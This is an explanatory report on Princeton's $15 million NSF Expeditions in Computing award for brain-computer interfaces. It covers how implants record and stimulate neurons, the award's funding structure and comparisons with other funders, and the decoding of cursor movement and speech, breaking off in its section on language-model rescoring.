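# Princeton's $15 million NSF award for brain-computer interfaces

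## What did Princeton announce, and what is a brain-computer interface?

On 4 December 2026 Princeton University's engineering school announced a $15 million award from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for research on brain-computer interfaces, systems that connect a brain directly to a machine. The NSF, a federal agency that funds basic research, is providing the money through Expeditions in Computing, its program for large, long-term computing projects. *Initiative to develop brain-computer interfaces receives $15 million in federal funding* (Princeton Engineering, 2026) describes the project as "a broad effort to transform brain-computer interfaces".

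That aim could cover almost anything in the field, from surgery to software, but the choice of program narrows it somewhat. NSF's computer science directorate funds the Expeditions awards, which, according to NSF's *Expeditions in Computing Awards*, support research with a horizon of at least a decade. The award therefore suggests an interest in the chips, algorithms and software that link the brain to the device, more than in a treatment that is nearly ready for patients.

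A brain-computer interface, or BCI, records brain activity and turns it into commands for a device, stimulates the brain, or does both. Nearly every other way of controlling a computer depends on muscles, whether to press keys, speak into a microphone or move the eyes for an eye tracker. A spinal cord injury, a stroke or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling muscles) can cut the route from brain to muscle while leaving much of the brain's activity intact. Neurons still fire when the person tries to move or speak, and a BCI picks up that activity before it reaches the damage. According to Brown University (2026), the neuroscientist John Donoghue won a 2026 Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering for pioneering interfaces that restore voluntary communication and limb function to people with paralysis.

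The term also covers systems that have little to do with paralysis. National Academies Press includes devices that monitor alertness, help to diagnose brain disorders or control computer games, and it counts brain scanners among the recording methods. Some of these systems are "passive" BCIs, which respond to a person's mental state, such as drowsiness, without any deliberate effort by the user. LIMSWiki's *Brain–computer interface* credits Thorsten Zander with introducing the idea in 2011. The category has no sharp boundary. Whether a cochlear implant counts as a BCI, for example, is largely a matter of taste, because it sends electrical signals to the auditory nerve, just outside the brain.

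Most BCIs do one job. *A Ubiquitous Brain-Computer Interface for Supplementing Cognitive and Motor Functions*, NSF's summary of a much smaller grant, criticizes the field because a typical system records only from the brain region associated with its task, and its designers build everything after that around the task. A device for moving a cursor is therefore not much use for detecting seizures, even though both need many of the same parts.

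### From a neuron to a device

Suppose a woman with paralysed arms wants to move a cursor to the right. Surgeons have placed an electrode (a small metal contact) in her motor cortex, the strip of the brain's outer layer that helps direct movement.

The signal starts in a neuron near that electrode. At rest, the voltage inside the cell is about 70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) lower than outside. Inputs from other neurons raise or lower this voltage. If it passes a threshold, pores in the cell's membrane open and charged atoms rush through. The voltage jumps by roughly 100 millivolts and falls back, all in about a millisecond. This pulse is called a spike. One neuron's spikes all look much alike, so a BCI relies on their timing and number. The neuron might fire ten times a second while the woman rests and forty times a second when she tries to move her hand to the right.

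The electrode sits outside the cell, where the spike is far weaker than it is inside. A spike recorded there is typically between 50 and a few hundred microvolts (millionths of a volt), and beyond about a tenth of a millimetre from the cell it is lost in the background noise. A single electrode can therefore pick out the spikes of only a handful of neurons.

It also picks up a slower signal called a field potential. When neurons pass inputs to one another, small currents flow through the surrounding tissue, and the currents of thousands of cells add up to a voltage that rises and falls over tens or hundreds of milliseconds. Field potentials spread much further than spikes, which is why electrodes outside the brain can detect them. They are less detailed, though, because they combine the activity of many cells and don't show which cell did what. An electrode inside the cortex records both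 signals at once, and engineers separate them by frequency. Spikes show up mostly above about 300 cycles a second and field potentials mostly below.

A wire carries the mixture to an amplifier. A 100-microvolt signal is easily lost, since muscles, mains electricity and movement of the wire can produce larger voltages, so designers put the amplifier as close to the electrode as they can. The amplifier makes the signal perhaps a thousand times larger, which brings 100 microvolts up to a tenth of a volt. It also adds noise, which has to stay within a few microvolts or it will hide the smaller spikes.

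Next comes the digitiser, which measures the voltage at regular intervals and writes each measurement down as a number. How often it has to measure depends on how fast the signal changes. The scalp device in iHuman Lab's *Neurable Research Grant* (2026) has 12 channels, a channel being one stream of recorded signal, usually from one electrode. It takes 500 samples a second with 24 bits each, so the whole device produces

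12 × 500 × 24 = 144,000 bits per second.

Sampling 500 times a second would miss most spikes. To capture their shape, researchers commonly take about 30,000 samples a second. At 16 bits per sample, a single channel produces 480,000 bits per second. One electrode in the cortex can therefore produce more than three times as much data as all twelve scalp electrodes combined, and a thousand cortical electrodes would produce 480 million bits per second.

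Few of those bits carry information about the cursor. A processor reduces them to features, the quantities that carry information about what the user is trying to do. For spikes, a common feature is the number of times the voltage crosses a set threshold in each window of, say, 20 milliseconds. That reduces 600 samples to one small number. For field potentials, the feature is often the strength of the signal within a band of frequencies. Choosing features well saves much computation. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026), from the University of Florida, describes a scalp system that lets people write by thinking and that computes 85 features from the recording. When the researchers cut the number to 10, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point and the latency, the delay before the system responds, fell to about 203 milliseconds per character.

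The features go to the decoder, the algorithm that estimates from neural signals what a person is trying to say or do. One neuron is weak evidence because its firing varies between attempts even when the intention is the same, so the decoder pools many channels and learns how each relates to the user's aims. To train it, researchers record neural signals while the user repeatedly attempts known movements or words. The US National Institutes of Health grant summary *Bayesian time warping for data-efficient communication brain-computer interfaces* identifies this repetition as a practical obstacle for many patients. People who tire quickly have to do a lot of work before the device does anything for them.

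The system then turns the decoder's estimate into a command, which may be a choice from a list, such as a letter, or a continuous instruction, such as a cursor speed and direction updated many times a second. The woman watches the cursor and adjusts her effort if it drifts. Her corrections change the next few milliseconds of neural activity, which the system also records. If the cursor lags well behind her intention, she corrects for an error that the system has already fixed, and the cursor overshoots.

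Designers differ on where to put this equipment. In many research systems, a cable runs from the electrodes through the skin to a rack of computers. BISC, a very thin implant developed by Columbia University and its partners, puts much of the equipment on one chip. According to element14 Community, the chip holds the recording and stimulation circuits, data converters, control logic, a radio and a circuit that receives power wirelessly. A battery-powered relay outside the body supplies that power and passes data to a computer, connecting to it as an ordinary WiFi device. The radio link carries up to 100 million bits per second, which is fast for an implant but only about a fifth of what a thousand channels would produce at the sampling rate above. To use that many channels, a designer has to sample them less often, send only some of them at a time, or do part of the computing inside the head.

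### From a device back to the brain

Stimulation reverses this process. A processor selects a pattern of pulses, a circuit converts the pattern into electric current, and an electrode passes the current into the tissue. The current changes the voltage across the membranes of nearby neurons, and any neurons that reach their threshold fire. Stimulators usually deliver pulses in pairs, with the second removing the charge the first delivered, because leftover charge corrodes the electrode and injures tissue.

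What a person notices depends on which part of the brain is stimulated. People with paralysis have reported feeling pressure or tingling in their own hands when researchers stimulated the part of the cortex that handles touch. A robotic hand with pressure sensors can use this kind of stimulation to give its user some sense of how firmly it is gripping. The stimulators that most patients have are much less precise. Columbia University's *Researchers Revolutionize Brain-Computer Interfaces Using Silicon Electronics* (2017) described the implants then used against the symptoms of Parkinson's disease and epilepsy as having only a handful of electrodes.

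Some systems record brain activity and stimulate the brain in response, quickly enough to affect what happens next. Neuroscientists call this closed-loop operation. The clearest example is in epilepsy, where a seizure often begins in one area as an abnormal rhythm in the field potential and then spreads. An implant that recognises the rhythm early can stimulate the area to try to stop the spread. The company NeuroPace has sold such a device in the United States for more than a decade, and research groups want ones they can program more freely. *A flexible, low power, multi-channel, real-time BCI for seizure monitoring and Modulation*, the NIH summary of a 2024 grant to Yale University, describes a plan to run both detection and control on one programmable device and test it in a model of epilepsy.

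It is difficult for an implant to stimulate the brain and record from it at the same time. A stimulation pulse can reach volts, while the signals the implant records are tens of thousands of times smaller. The pulse overwhelms the amplifiers, and for some milliseconds afterwards the implant records little except interference from the pulse. Designers can switch the amplifiers off during each pulse, which loses data, or estimate the interference and subtract it, which takes computing power.

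Abhishek Bhattacharjee, who led the Yale grant, works on the computing side of this problem, and Princeton's Department of Computer Science hired him as a professor starting in July 2026. In the abstract of an October talk, published in Mind in Vitro's *MiV Seminar* (2026), he argues that better BCIs depend on computer systems that balance power, latency and bandwidth while decoding brain activity, stimulating neurons and controlling assistive devices. His argument explains why a computing program might be interested in brain implants, but he does not mention the NSF award, and it would be a mistake to treat the abstract as the plan for the new project.

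### Where the electrodes go

Every later step depends on what the electrodes pick up, which depends mostly on how close they are to the neurons. Getting closer requires more surgery. Electrodes can be placed in four main positions. The channel numbers below are typical of systems used in people, not physical limits.

| Position | Signal | Surgery and main physical risks | Channels |
|---|---|---|---|
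| On the scalp | Field potentials blurred over several square centimetres of cortex | No surgery; some skin irritation | About 8 to 256 |
| In a blood vessel | Field potentials from cortex near the vessel | Catheter through a vein; clots, damage to the vessel | 16 in the best-known device |
| On the brain's surface | Field potentials from patches a few millimetres across | Opening in the skull; bleeding, infection | Dozens to a few hundred |
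| Inside the cortex | Spikes from individual neurons, plus local field potentials | Opening in the skull and damage to tissue; bleeding, infection, scarring | About 100 to more than 1,000 |

Scalp recording, or electroencephalography (EEG), is by far the easiest method to try, but the skull conducts electricity poorly and spreads the signal sideways. A field potential reaches the skin only if a large patch of cortex is active in sync, and by then it measures tens of microvolts. Blinking or clenching the jaw produces larger voltages than that.

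Even so, a good decoder can get a lot out of EEG. The University of Florida system reached 89.83% accuracy with its full set of features, and it ran on a small portable computer without a cloud server. That result matters to anyone whose alternative is brain surgery. But if that accuracy holds for each letter and errors are independent, the system will spell a five-letter word correctly only about 58% of the time, though spelling-correction software would help. Typing each letter also takes longer than the 203-millisecond latency, because the user has to think through the letter before the system can recognise it.

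Electrodes placed on the brain's surface record signals before the skull blurs them. Surgeons have used them for decades to find where a patient's seizures begin, so their short-term risks are well known. A surgeon opens the skull and lays a thin sheet of contacts on the cortex, usually beneath the tough membrane that covers the brain. Each contact records a patch a few millimetres across, which is fine enough to separate the areas controlling the lips from those controlling the tongue. This makes the sheets well suited to decoding speech. They seldom detect the spikes of single neurons, but their recordings tend to stay fairly steady from month to month because nothing pierces the cortex.

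Only electrodes inside the cortex reliably record spikes from individual cells. The standard research device, the Utah array, is a square of silicon about four millimetres across with around a hundred needles, each 1 to 1.5 millimetres long. Neuralink, a US company, instead uses a robot to sew in flexible threads that carry 1,024 electrodes. Spikes are the most detailed signal of intended movement that current electrodes can record, but the recordings are hard to keep stable. The brain shifts slightly with every heartbeat and breath, and the electrode provokes scarring that separates it from nearby cells. Since an electrode detects spikes only from about a tenth of a millimetre away, a very small movement can make it pick up a different neuron or none at all. The decoder then needs recalibration, which means refitting it to the changed signals.

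Doctors can also place electrodes near the brain through a blood vessel, without opening the skull. The company Synchron makes a mesh tube with 16 electrodes, similar to the stents that hold arteries open. A doctor threads it through a vein in the neck into a large vein that runs along the top of the brain, next to the motor cortex, where it expands against the vessel wall. The electrodes sit inside the skull, so they avoid most of the blurring that affects EEG, but the vessel wall and the brain's coverings still separate them from the neurons, and they do not record individual spikes. Patients take drugs to prevent clots. A greater limitation is that the device can go only where there is a wide enough vein. It can pick up a simple command, such as a click, from the motor cortex, but covering the areas involved in speech this way would be much harder.

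No position is best in every respect, so the right choice depends on the user. Someone who cannot speak or move may reasonably accept brain surgery for a faster and more accurate device. Surgery is very hard to justify for a healthy person who wants to type without a keyboard, so EEG is likely to remain their only sensible option for some time.

The channel counts in the table may be misleading, because electrodes and channels are different things. BISC, which lies on the brain's surface, has 65,536 electrodes but can record from at most 1,024 of them at once. Other engineers have tried to spread the recording over many separate implants. Brown University's *Brown to receive up to $19M to engineer next-generation brain-computer interface* (2017) described a plan, funded by the US military's research agency DARPA, for a wireless system of thousands of tiny devices that would both record and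 stimulate. In either design, more electrodes help the user only if the electronics can handle the extra channels. Each channel in use needs amplification and a share of the digitiser's time, and adds to the data that the implant must transmit or process with limited power.

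## What is an NSF Expeditions award, and how large is this one?

The amplifiers, decoder and radio in a brain implant all draw on the same small supply of power, so changing one affects the others. Redesigning them together takes several kinds of specialists and several years, more than most computer science grants can pay for. According to NSF's *Expeditions in Computing* (2026), the agency's ordinary computing programs fund everything from small projects with one lead researcher to teams that receive about $1 million a year. An Expedition can receive up to $15 million over seven years.

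NSF publishes the rules for each program in a document called a solicitation. The dates of Princeton's award fit an older Expeditions solicitation, NSF 20-544, titled *Expeditions in Computing*. Under it, NSF set deadlines of 20 June 2024 for preliminary proposals and 9 July 2025 for full ones, and told teams to plan on starting about eleven months after the second deadline, or around June 2026. On that schedule, the Princeton team submitted its first proposal almost two and a half years before the university announced the award. The current solicitation, which replaced NSF 20-544 and is dated 17 August 2026, cannot have governed the award, because the first proposals under it were due on 2 December, two days before the announcement.

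### How NSF chooses and checks a project

Under the 2020 rules, only US universities that teach computing up to doctoral level can lead a project or join as full partners. They may pass some of the money to other US colleges and to certain non-profit organisations. Companies, national laboratories and foreign institutions can take part, but NSF will not pay them. An implant manufacturer working with the Princeton team, for example, would have to cover its own costs.

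A team applying for an Expeditions award must first submit an eleven-page preliminary proposal and a single slide for reviewers to look at during their discussions. NSF then invites some teams to write a full proposal of up to 25 pages. No researcher can join more than one proposal in the same competition.

An NSF program officer reads each proposal and usually sends it to three to ten outside experts. They judge it on the two criteria every NSF proposal has to meet, intellectual merit (how much it could add to knowledge) and broader impacts (how much it could benefit society). For an Expedition, the reviewers also consider whether the problem is big enough to justify the money, whether it needs seven years, and whether the leaders can manage such a large group. The applicants have to show that they would achieve more together than they would with smaller grants. This is fairly easy to show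 for brain-computer interfaces, since a chip designer needs to know which computations the decoder requires and the decoder's designer needs to know how much power the chip can spare.

Winning the competition does not secure the full $15 million. NSF divides the seven years into three phases with a spending limit for each:

| Phase | Years | Most the team can receive | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
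| Acceleration | 1–2 | $3 million | $1.5 million |
| Steady state | 3–5 | $9 million | $3 million |
| Wrap-up | 6–7 | $3 million | $1.5 million |

NSF plans a site visit in Year 2 to decide whether to fund the project for Years 3 to 5, and another in Year 5 to decide whether to fund the last two years. It can add visits in Years 4 and 6. A project that failed its first review would receive at most a fifth of the advertised sum. If Princeton's work starts around the time of the announcement, the first visit will come by late 2028 and the second by late 2031.

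### What the money pays for

The three limits add up to exactly $15 million, so a team can receive the full amount only by running for all seven years. The average is

$15 million ÷ 7 ≈ $2.14 million per year.

Spread over five years, $15 million would provide $3 million a year, which the Princeton team can reach only in the middle phase. The 2020 rules gave teams much more time but only slightly more money per year. Before then, an Expedition could receive up to $10 million over five years, or $2 million a year.

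The researchers do not get all of this to spend on research. Universities charge grants for overhead, also called indirect costs, which covers buildings, electricity, libraries and administration. Each university negotiates a rate with the government, and at large research universities it is often between 50% and 65%. At a rate of 60%, used here only as an example, every dollar spent on the research itself adds 60 cents of overhead. An average year would then look like this:

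$2.14 million ÷ 1.6 ≈ $1.34 million for research, and about $0.80 million for overhead.

The actual share for overhead would be somewhat lower, because universities don't charge it on major equipment, graduate tuition or most of the money they pass to partners, though the partners charge their own overhead.

Salaries take most of what is left. A doctoral student or postdoctoral researcher costs a grant very roughly $100,000 a year, including benefits or tuition, so $1.34 million would pay for about thirteen people and nothing else. The money available in each of the first two years would pay for about nine. NSF also expects the leadership team to include a project coordinator, and under the 2020 rules, applicants were to set aside money for expert help in bringing underrepresented groups into computing. Equipment comes out of the same budget. Manufacturing a small batch of a custom chip can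 cost from tens of thousands to several hundred thousand dollars, and the first version rarely works perfectly.

This amount is enough to fund a serious research group across a few laboratories, but not a large clinical trial of a new implant, which needs surgeons, hospital time, years of follow-up and a device built to medical standards.

### What earlier Expeditions delivered

In its August 2026 solicitation, NSF describes three past successes. A 2008 project on mobile internet helped to develop software-defined networking, in which a central program controls how traffic moves through a network, so engineers no longer have to set up each device separately. This is now standard in data centers. A 2012 project on large-scale data analysis produced methods that companies use for recommendations and financial services, and led to several startups. NSF does not name the most valuable startup,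 but the description fits Databricks, whose founders came from the project's laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley.

The 2009 RoboBees project is a closer parallel to brain implants, because its researchers also had to fit sensing, control and power into a tiny device. They achieved the first controlled flight of an insect-sized robot and later built what was then the lightest vehicle to sustain flight without a cable. To make these robots, they invented a way of building small machines from flat layers that fold up like a pop-up book, and other engineers are adapting such techniques for surgical robots. NSF also mentions crop pollination as a use, but farmers still rely on living bees.

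These results are impressive, but NSF picked them to advertise the program and did not list unsuccessful projects. All three also had other funding and ideas behind them, so it is hard to tell how much the Expeditions money contributed. Still, the results suggest that an Expedition can matter a great deal without delivering the product its proposal described.

Mind in Vitro is a better guide to Princeton's award because it has the same budget and deals with neurons. According to the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *An NSF Expedition in Computing*, it received $15 million over seven years and was one of two winners in the 2022 round. HigherGov, a government grants and contracts database, lists it under NSF 20-544, the solicitation that fits Princeton's dates. Mind in Vitro's researchers want to build computers and robots partly out of living nerve cells. That is almost the reverse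 of a brain-computer interface, but both need electronics to record from and stimulate neurons.

The project's most useful product so far may be its open-source system for recording from and stimulating neurons in a dish, which has modules that other laboratories can rearrange. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025), a review of the field, reports a cost reduction of more than tenfold compared with existing equipment. Groups that could not afford such experiments before can now run them, even if no one ever builds a useful living computer.

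The computing is at a much earlier stage. *Computing with Living Neurons* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers grew neurons from mouse stem cells on a grid of 128 electrodes. The cells respond to light and mature in about two weeks. The researchers feed in data as timed pulses of light, and the network responds with a complicated pattern of activity. They leave the living network as it is and train only a conventional program to read the pattern, an approach called reservoir computing. Each culture is different and eventually dies, which is an obvious weakness. The paper introduces a technique called Knowledge Transplant, intended to carry what the system has learned from one culture to the next, but claims only that the findings "hint at the possibility" of learning that builds up across generations of cultures.

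Other members of the project have worked on robots. Mind in Vitro's publication list includes a 2025 *Science Advances* paper on a soft swimming robot driven by muscle, as well as papers on planning for groups of robots and on how brain networks relate to human intelligence. The program's flexibility allows this variety, but the variety makes it hard to judge from the list how close the team is to a living computer. The Parasol Lab, one of the participating groups, also mentions an ethics program built into the research, shared courses and projects with artists. These share the budget with the laboratory work.

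NSF's last round of Expeditions awards, in 2024, gave three projects a total of $36 million, an average of $12 million each. Harvard leads one, which aims to reduce the carbon emissions of computing, and the University of Texas at Austin leads another, which uses machine learning to run operating systems. Princeton's $15 million is the most an Expedition can receive and $3 million more than the 2024 average.

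### How the sum compares with other funding

The award is large for its field. NSF gave the multipurpose brain-computer interface project mentioned earlier $497,881, about a thirtieth of Princeton's award. An award of $15 million is less remarkable elsewhere in the agency. NSF is spending $90 million over five years on three new Science and Technology Centers, or about $6 million a year for each, and it gave eight quantum research institutes more than $290 million in total.

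The US military has spent more on brain implants, and faster. In 2017 its research agency, DARPA, awarded $65 million for implants that might one day help restore hearing, vision or speech (Mukherjee, 2017, *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Fund Brain-Computer Interfaces*). Six teams shared the money (Discover Magazine, *DARPA Is Spending $65 Million to Meld Mind and Machine*). Brown University's team could receive up to $19 million. Columbia University's team got $15.8 million over four years, which is close to Princeton's total but almost twice as much per year.

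DARPA also asked for something more specific, implants that could communicate with as many as a million neurons, and it could pay companies as well as universities to build them. The Columbia team's work led to the BISC implant. Such a program suits engineers who already know roughly what they want to make. An Expedition gives researchers more freedom to change their minds, which is valuable if no one yet knows how best to divide the computing between the implant and the outside world.

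Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, works more like DARPA. Its Precision Neurotechnologies program has $84.2 million over four years, and one team received about $5.9 million of that, according to Rice University's *Rice labs tapped for brain research by UK funding agency*. Kaiyuan Yang, an engineer at Rice, is working on power and data links for a network of miniature implants, each with separate chips for power, recording and stimulation. Rice is in Texas, so ARIA evidently funds work abroad, which NSF generally does not do under the Expeditions rules. In November 2026 ARIA also gave £3.66 million to a team developing sensors that could read brain activity from inside blood vessels, according to Imperial College London's *Engineering meets neuroscience in ARIA-funded project to monitor the brain* (2026).

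The National Institutes of Health, through its BRAIN Initiative, is the largest public funder of brain technology in the United States. The Department of Health and Human Services (2026) says the initiative focuses on tools to map, monitor and modulate brain circuits, with the aim of eventually treating and curing brain disorders. It funds research in animals and people, including early studies of implants. Its budget fell from $680 million in 2023 to about $321 million in 2025. That is still far more than a single Expeditions award, but the initiative divides it among hundreds of projects, many of them unrelated to brain-computer interfaces.

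Private investors have put far more into single companies than any of these agencies has given to one team. Neuralink raised $650 million in June 2025, more than forty times Princeton's award, and Synchron raised $200 million that November. Companies at this stage need the money for factories, surgical equipment, clinical trials and regulatory approval. They have little reason to publish a chip design that a competitor could copy. Investors do sometimes back work that is years from a product. Merge Labs, co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, raised about $250 million in January 2026 to develop new kinds of interface, so academic researchers can no longer assume that only they will pursue long-term questions.

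| Funding | Total | Length | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton's Expedition | $15 million | 7 years | $2.1 million |
| One NSF Science and Technology Center | About $30 million | 5 years | $6 million |
| Columbia's DARPA grant | $15.8 million | 4 years | $4.0 million |
| ARIA's Precision Neurotechnologies, all teams | $84.2 million | 4 years | $21 million |
| Neuralink's June 2025 round | $650 million | No fixed term | – |

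Princeton has the longest period of support in the table and the least money per year. This suits doctoral students, who need five or six years to finish, and designs that need several versions, but it is poorly suited to getting a product to patients quickly.

### NSF's budget and the new rules

The award runs for seven years, which is a long time to depend on an agency whose budget Congress sets annually. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the White House proposed cutting NSF's budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion, but Congress approved about $8.75 billion, a cut of roughly 3%. Princeton's whole award is less than 0.2% of the approved budget, so NSF can easily afford it unless Congress makes a much deeper cut.

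The greater danger may be a change in the agency's priorities. In 2025 NSF cancelled more than a thousand active grants. It also tried to cap overhead on new university grants at 15%, but a federal judge struck down the cap. In the August 2026 rules, NSF warns applicants that awards may include "termination for convenience" provisions, which let the government end a grant even when the recipient has done nothing wrong. Those rules don't apply to Princeton's proposal, but NSF sets each grant's terms in its award notice, so Princeton's could contain a similar clause.

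The new solicitation keeps the $15 million limit, the three phases and the site visits. NSF no longer requires a plan for broadening participation in computing, and when proposals are otherwise equal, it may now favor universities with lower overhead rates. It also expects to support six to eight Expeditions at a time, down from ten to twelve. Since projects last seven years and competitions are held every two years, that implies about two winners per round instead of about three.

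NSF has also removed its Innovation Transition scheme, which helped teams in their last two years move their results into industry. A company had to commit at least three years of funding, and NSF would then add up to a third of the company's contribution, capped at $1.5 million per project. Princeton's team would have become eligible in about 2031. Unless NSF brings the scheme back, a team with a promising chip then will have to persuade a company or another agency to fund the next step without NSF's matching money.

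## How does a computer turn brain signals into words and movement?

The system first reduces the recorded voltage to spike counts, which a decoder uses to estimate a word or a cursor speed. The steps that produce the counts are nearly the same for every task. The decoding models differ a lot, because a decoder must update a cursor's velocity many times a second but can wait until the user finishes a sentence to decode it.

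### From voltage to spike counts

*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for T15, a man with ALS in the trial. He has 256 electrodes in the part of the motor cortex that controls speech. His system takes 30,000 samples a second from each electrode and keeps only the frequencies between 250 and 5,000 cycles a second. This removes the slow field potentials and leaves spikes mixed with noise. Some of the noise is interference that reaches a whole array of electrodes at once, while a spike reaches only the electrodes next to the cell. The software therefore estimates how much of each electrode's signal is shared with the other electrodes and subtracts that part.

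Outside the cell, a spike appears mainly as a brief dip in voltage, so the threshold for detecting one is negative. T15's system sets the threshold at −4.5 times the signal's root mean square, a measure of the signal's typical size. If an electrode's root mean square is 10 microvolts, any dip below −45 microvolts counts as a spike.

A threshold closer to zero detects spikes from more distant neurons but also lets in more noise. *Replay of Learned Neural Firing Sequences during Rest in Human Motor Cortex*, a 2020 study, set the threshold at −3.5 times the signal's standard deviation for one participant. At that level, random noise alone would cross the threshold about six times a second on every electrode, compared with about once every eight seconds at −4.5 times.

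When two neurons are close to the same electrode, their threshold crossings go into the same count. Software can tell the neurons apart by the shape of their spikes, but that takes more computation, and decoders usually work nearly as well without it. T15's system adds a second feature, spike-band power, which is the average of the squared signal. It picks up spikes too small to cross the threshold. Two features from 256 electrodes make 512 numbers for every 20-millisecond bin, or 25,600 a second. The electrodes produce 7.68 million samples a second, so computing the features reduces the data by a factor of 300.

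Shorter bins let the device respond sooner but make the spike counts noisier. A neuron firing 40 times a second produces an average of four spikes in a 100-millisecond bin but only 0.8 in a 20-millisecond one, so most of the short bins contain one spike or none. Before decoding, the software rescales each feature by its recent average and spread so that an electrode with a high firing rate doesn't outweigh the others.

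### Moving a cursor with the Kalman filter

The standard way to turn spike counts into cursor movement is the Kalman filter, an algorithm from around 1960 for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. It rests on two equations. In the notation of *The influence of non-stationarity of spike signals on decoding performance*, a simulation study, they are:

State equation: vₜ = A vₜ₋₁ + δₜ, where δₜ ~ N(0, Q)

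Observation equation: rₜ = H vₜ + εₜ, where εₜ ~ N(0, R)

The symbols have these meanings:

- vₜ is the velocity the user intends in time bin t, and vₜ₋₁ is the velocity in the bin before.
- A describes how velocity carries over from one bin to the next.
- δₜ is the part of the change in velocity that A does not predict. N(0, Q) means that it varies randomly around zero with variance Q.
- rₜ is the spike count in bin t, with the resting count subtracted.
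- H is the change in spike count for each unit of velocity.
- εₜ is the noise in the spike count, which varies around zero with variance R.

The state equation reflects how rarely people change direction completely within a tenth of a second. The observation equation links firing to movement. In each bin, the filter predicts the velocity from the last estimate, calculates the spike count that velocity would produce, and corrects the prediction using the actual count.

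The woman's neuron fires ten times a second at rest and forty times a second when she tries to move right, or one spike and four spikes per 100-millisecond bin. If the three extra spikes correspond to an intended speed of 10 centimetres per second, then H = 0.3. In this example, A = 0.9, Q = 4.33 and R = 2.1. The filter's last estimate was 4 cm/s to the right, with a variance of 7, and the neuron now fires four times.

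The filter first predicts the new velocity and the variance of that prediction, P:

Predicted velocity = 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 cm/s

P = 0.9² × 7 + 4.33 = 10

At 3.6 cm/s, the neuron should produce 0.3 × 3.6 = 1.08 spikes above its resting count. It produced three, so she is probably trying to move faster than predicted. The Kalman gain, K, sets how far to trust this surprise:

K = P × H ÷ (H² × P + R) = 3 ÷ (0.9 + 2.1) = 1

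New velocity = 3.6 + 1 × (3 − 1.08) = 5.52 cm/s

The cursor moves about half a centimetre to the right before the next bin. The spikes alone implied 10 cm/s and the prediction was 3.6 cm/s. The filter's estimate is closer to the prediction because a single neuron is noisy. A larger R would make K smaller and the cursor slower to respond, while a larger Q would make the cursor respond faster but jitter more.

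The variance of the new estimate is (1 − K × H) × P = 0.7 × 10 = 7, the same as before, so the gain will be 1 in the next bin as well. A constant gain is common in practice. In *Less is more*, a study of cursor control, the gain settled quickly during calibration and the researchers then froze it, which left very little to compute in each bin.

A real decoder handles many channels and at least two directions, so v and r become lists of numbers, and A, H, Q, R and K become matrices. *Distinct roles of neuronal phenotypes during neurofeedback adaptation* uses a list of five numbers for the cursor: two positions, two velocities and a constant 1. The constant lets the model account for the resting firing rate.

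Researchers use least squares to find the values of A and H that best fit a set of calibration data, then estimate Q and R from the remaining errors. A person with paralysis can't supply real movements for calibration, so researchers show a target on a screen and assume that the user wants to go straight to it. *Making brain–machine interfaces robust to future neural variability*, a 2016 study in monkeys, describes a Kalman filter that builds in this assumption by rotating every recorded velocity towards the target before fitting the model. The assumption is reasonable for a simple task, but it mislabels the data whenever the user hesitates or looks at something else.

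The Kalman filter also assumes that firing rises in proportion to velocity, which is only roughly true. A recurrent neural network (RNN), which carries information from one bin to the next, can learn more complicated relationships. Card and colleagues replaced T15's linear cursor decoder with a small RNN trained on up to 44 earlier sessions. The average time he needed to gain control of the cursor each day fell from 2.0 minutes to 0.8.

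### Turning attempted speech into phonemes

Most speech decoders identify phonemes, the units of sound that make up words. American English has 39 of them, and "cat" uses three. A decoder that recognises all 39 can spell out words that the user never attempted in training. If it learned a separate pattern for each word instead, the user would have to attempt every word many times. Willett, Kunz and colleagues decoded attempted speech into text this way in *A high-performance speech neuroprosthesis* (2023), using phonemes, and many later systems follow the same design.

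T15's first speech decoder was a five-layer RNN. Every 80 milliseconds, it took the latest 280 milliseconds of features and gave a probability to each of 41 options: the 39 phonemes, silence, and a "blank" that means no new phoneme. After 600 days the researchers replaced it with a transformer, the kind of network used in modern language models. The transformer weighs all the earlier bins when it decodes the current one.

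Training such a network is difficult because researchers know which sentence the user was trying to say, but not exactly when each phoneme occurred. A person who can't speak makes no clear sound to mark where one phoneme ends and the next begins, and the timing varies between attempts. The NIH project on time warping estimates a range of possible alignments for each attempt and lines up the neural activity across attempts.

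Speech decoders more often use a method called connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which adds up every possible alignment instead of picking one. The network labels each time step, and a simple rule turns the labels into a phoneme sequence: merge repeated labels, then delete the blanks. Suppose that the user is trying to say "me", which has the phonemes M and EE, and that the network produces these probabilities over three steps:

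| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| EE | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Blank | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Five sequences of labels reduce to "me":

| Labels | Probability |
|---|---|
| M, M, EE | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.126 |
| M, EE, EE | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.168 |
| M, blank, EE | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.126 |
| Blank, M, EE | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.036 |
| M, EE, blank | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.084 |

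Together they give "me" a probability of 0.54. *ALIGN* (2026), which describes a speech decoder designed to cope with changing signals, writes the general rule as

L = −log Σ Πₜ P(πₜ | x)

Here x is the neural recording, πₜ is the label at step t, Π multiplies the probabilities along one sequence of labels, and Σ adds these products over all the sequences that reduce to the correct phonemes. L is the loss, which training is meant to reduce. In the example it is −log 0.54, or about 0.62. Training adjusts the network's settings to raise the probability of the correct phonemes, and the network gradually learns the timing on its own.

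The multiplication assumes that the labels at different steps are independent, given the recording. But phonemes depend on each other, because some combinations are common in English and others never occur. *Cross-subject decoding of human neural data for speech Brain Computer Interfaces* partly corrects for this by feeding the network's early phoneme predictions into its later layers. Most systems rely on a language model to correct for it.

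### Choosing among candidate sentences

A language model estimates how likely a sequence of words is, without using the neural signals. T15's system uses two kinds. An n-gram model, which predicts each word from the few words before it, helps build candidate sentences from the phoneme probabilities and a vocabulary of 125,000 words. The search keeps only the most promising candidates as it proceeds. When T15 finishes a sentence, a large language model rescores the remaining candidates.

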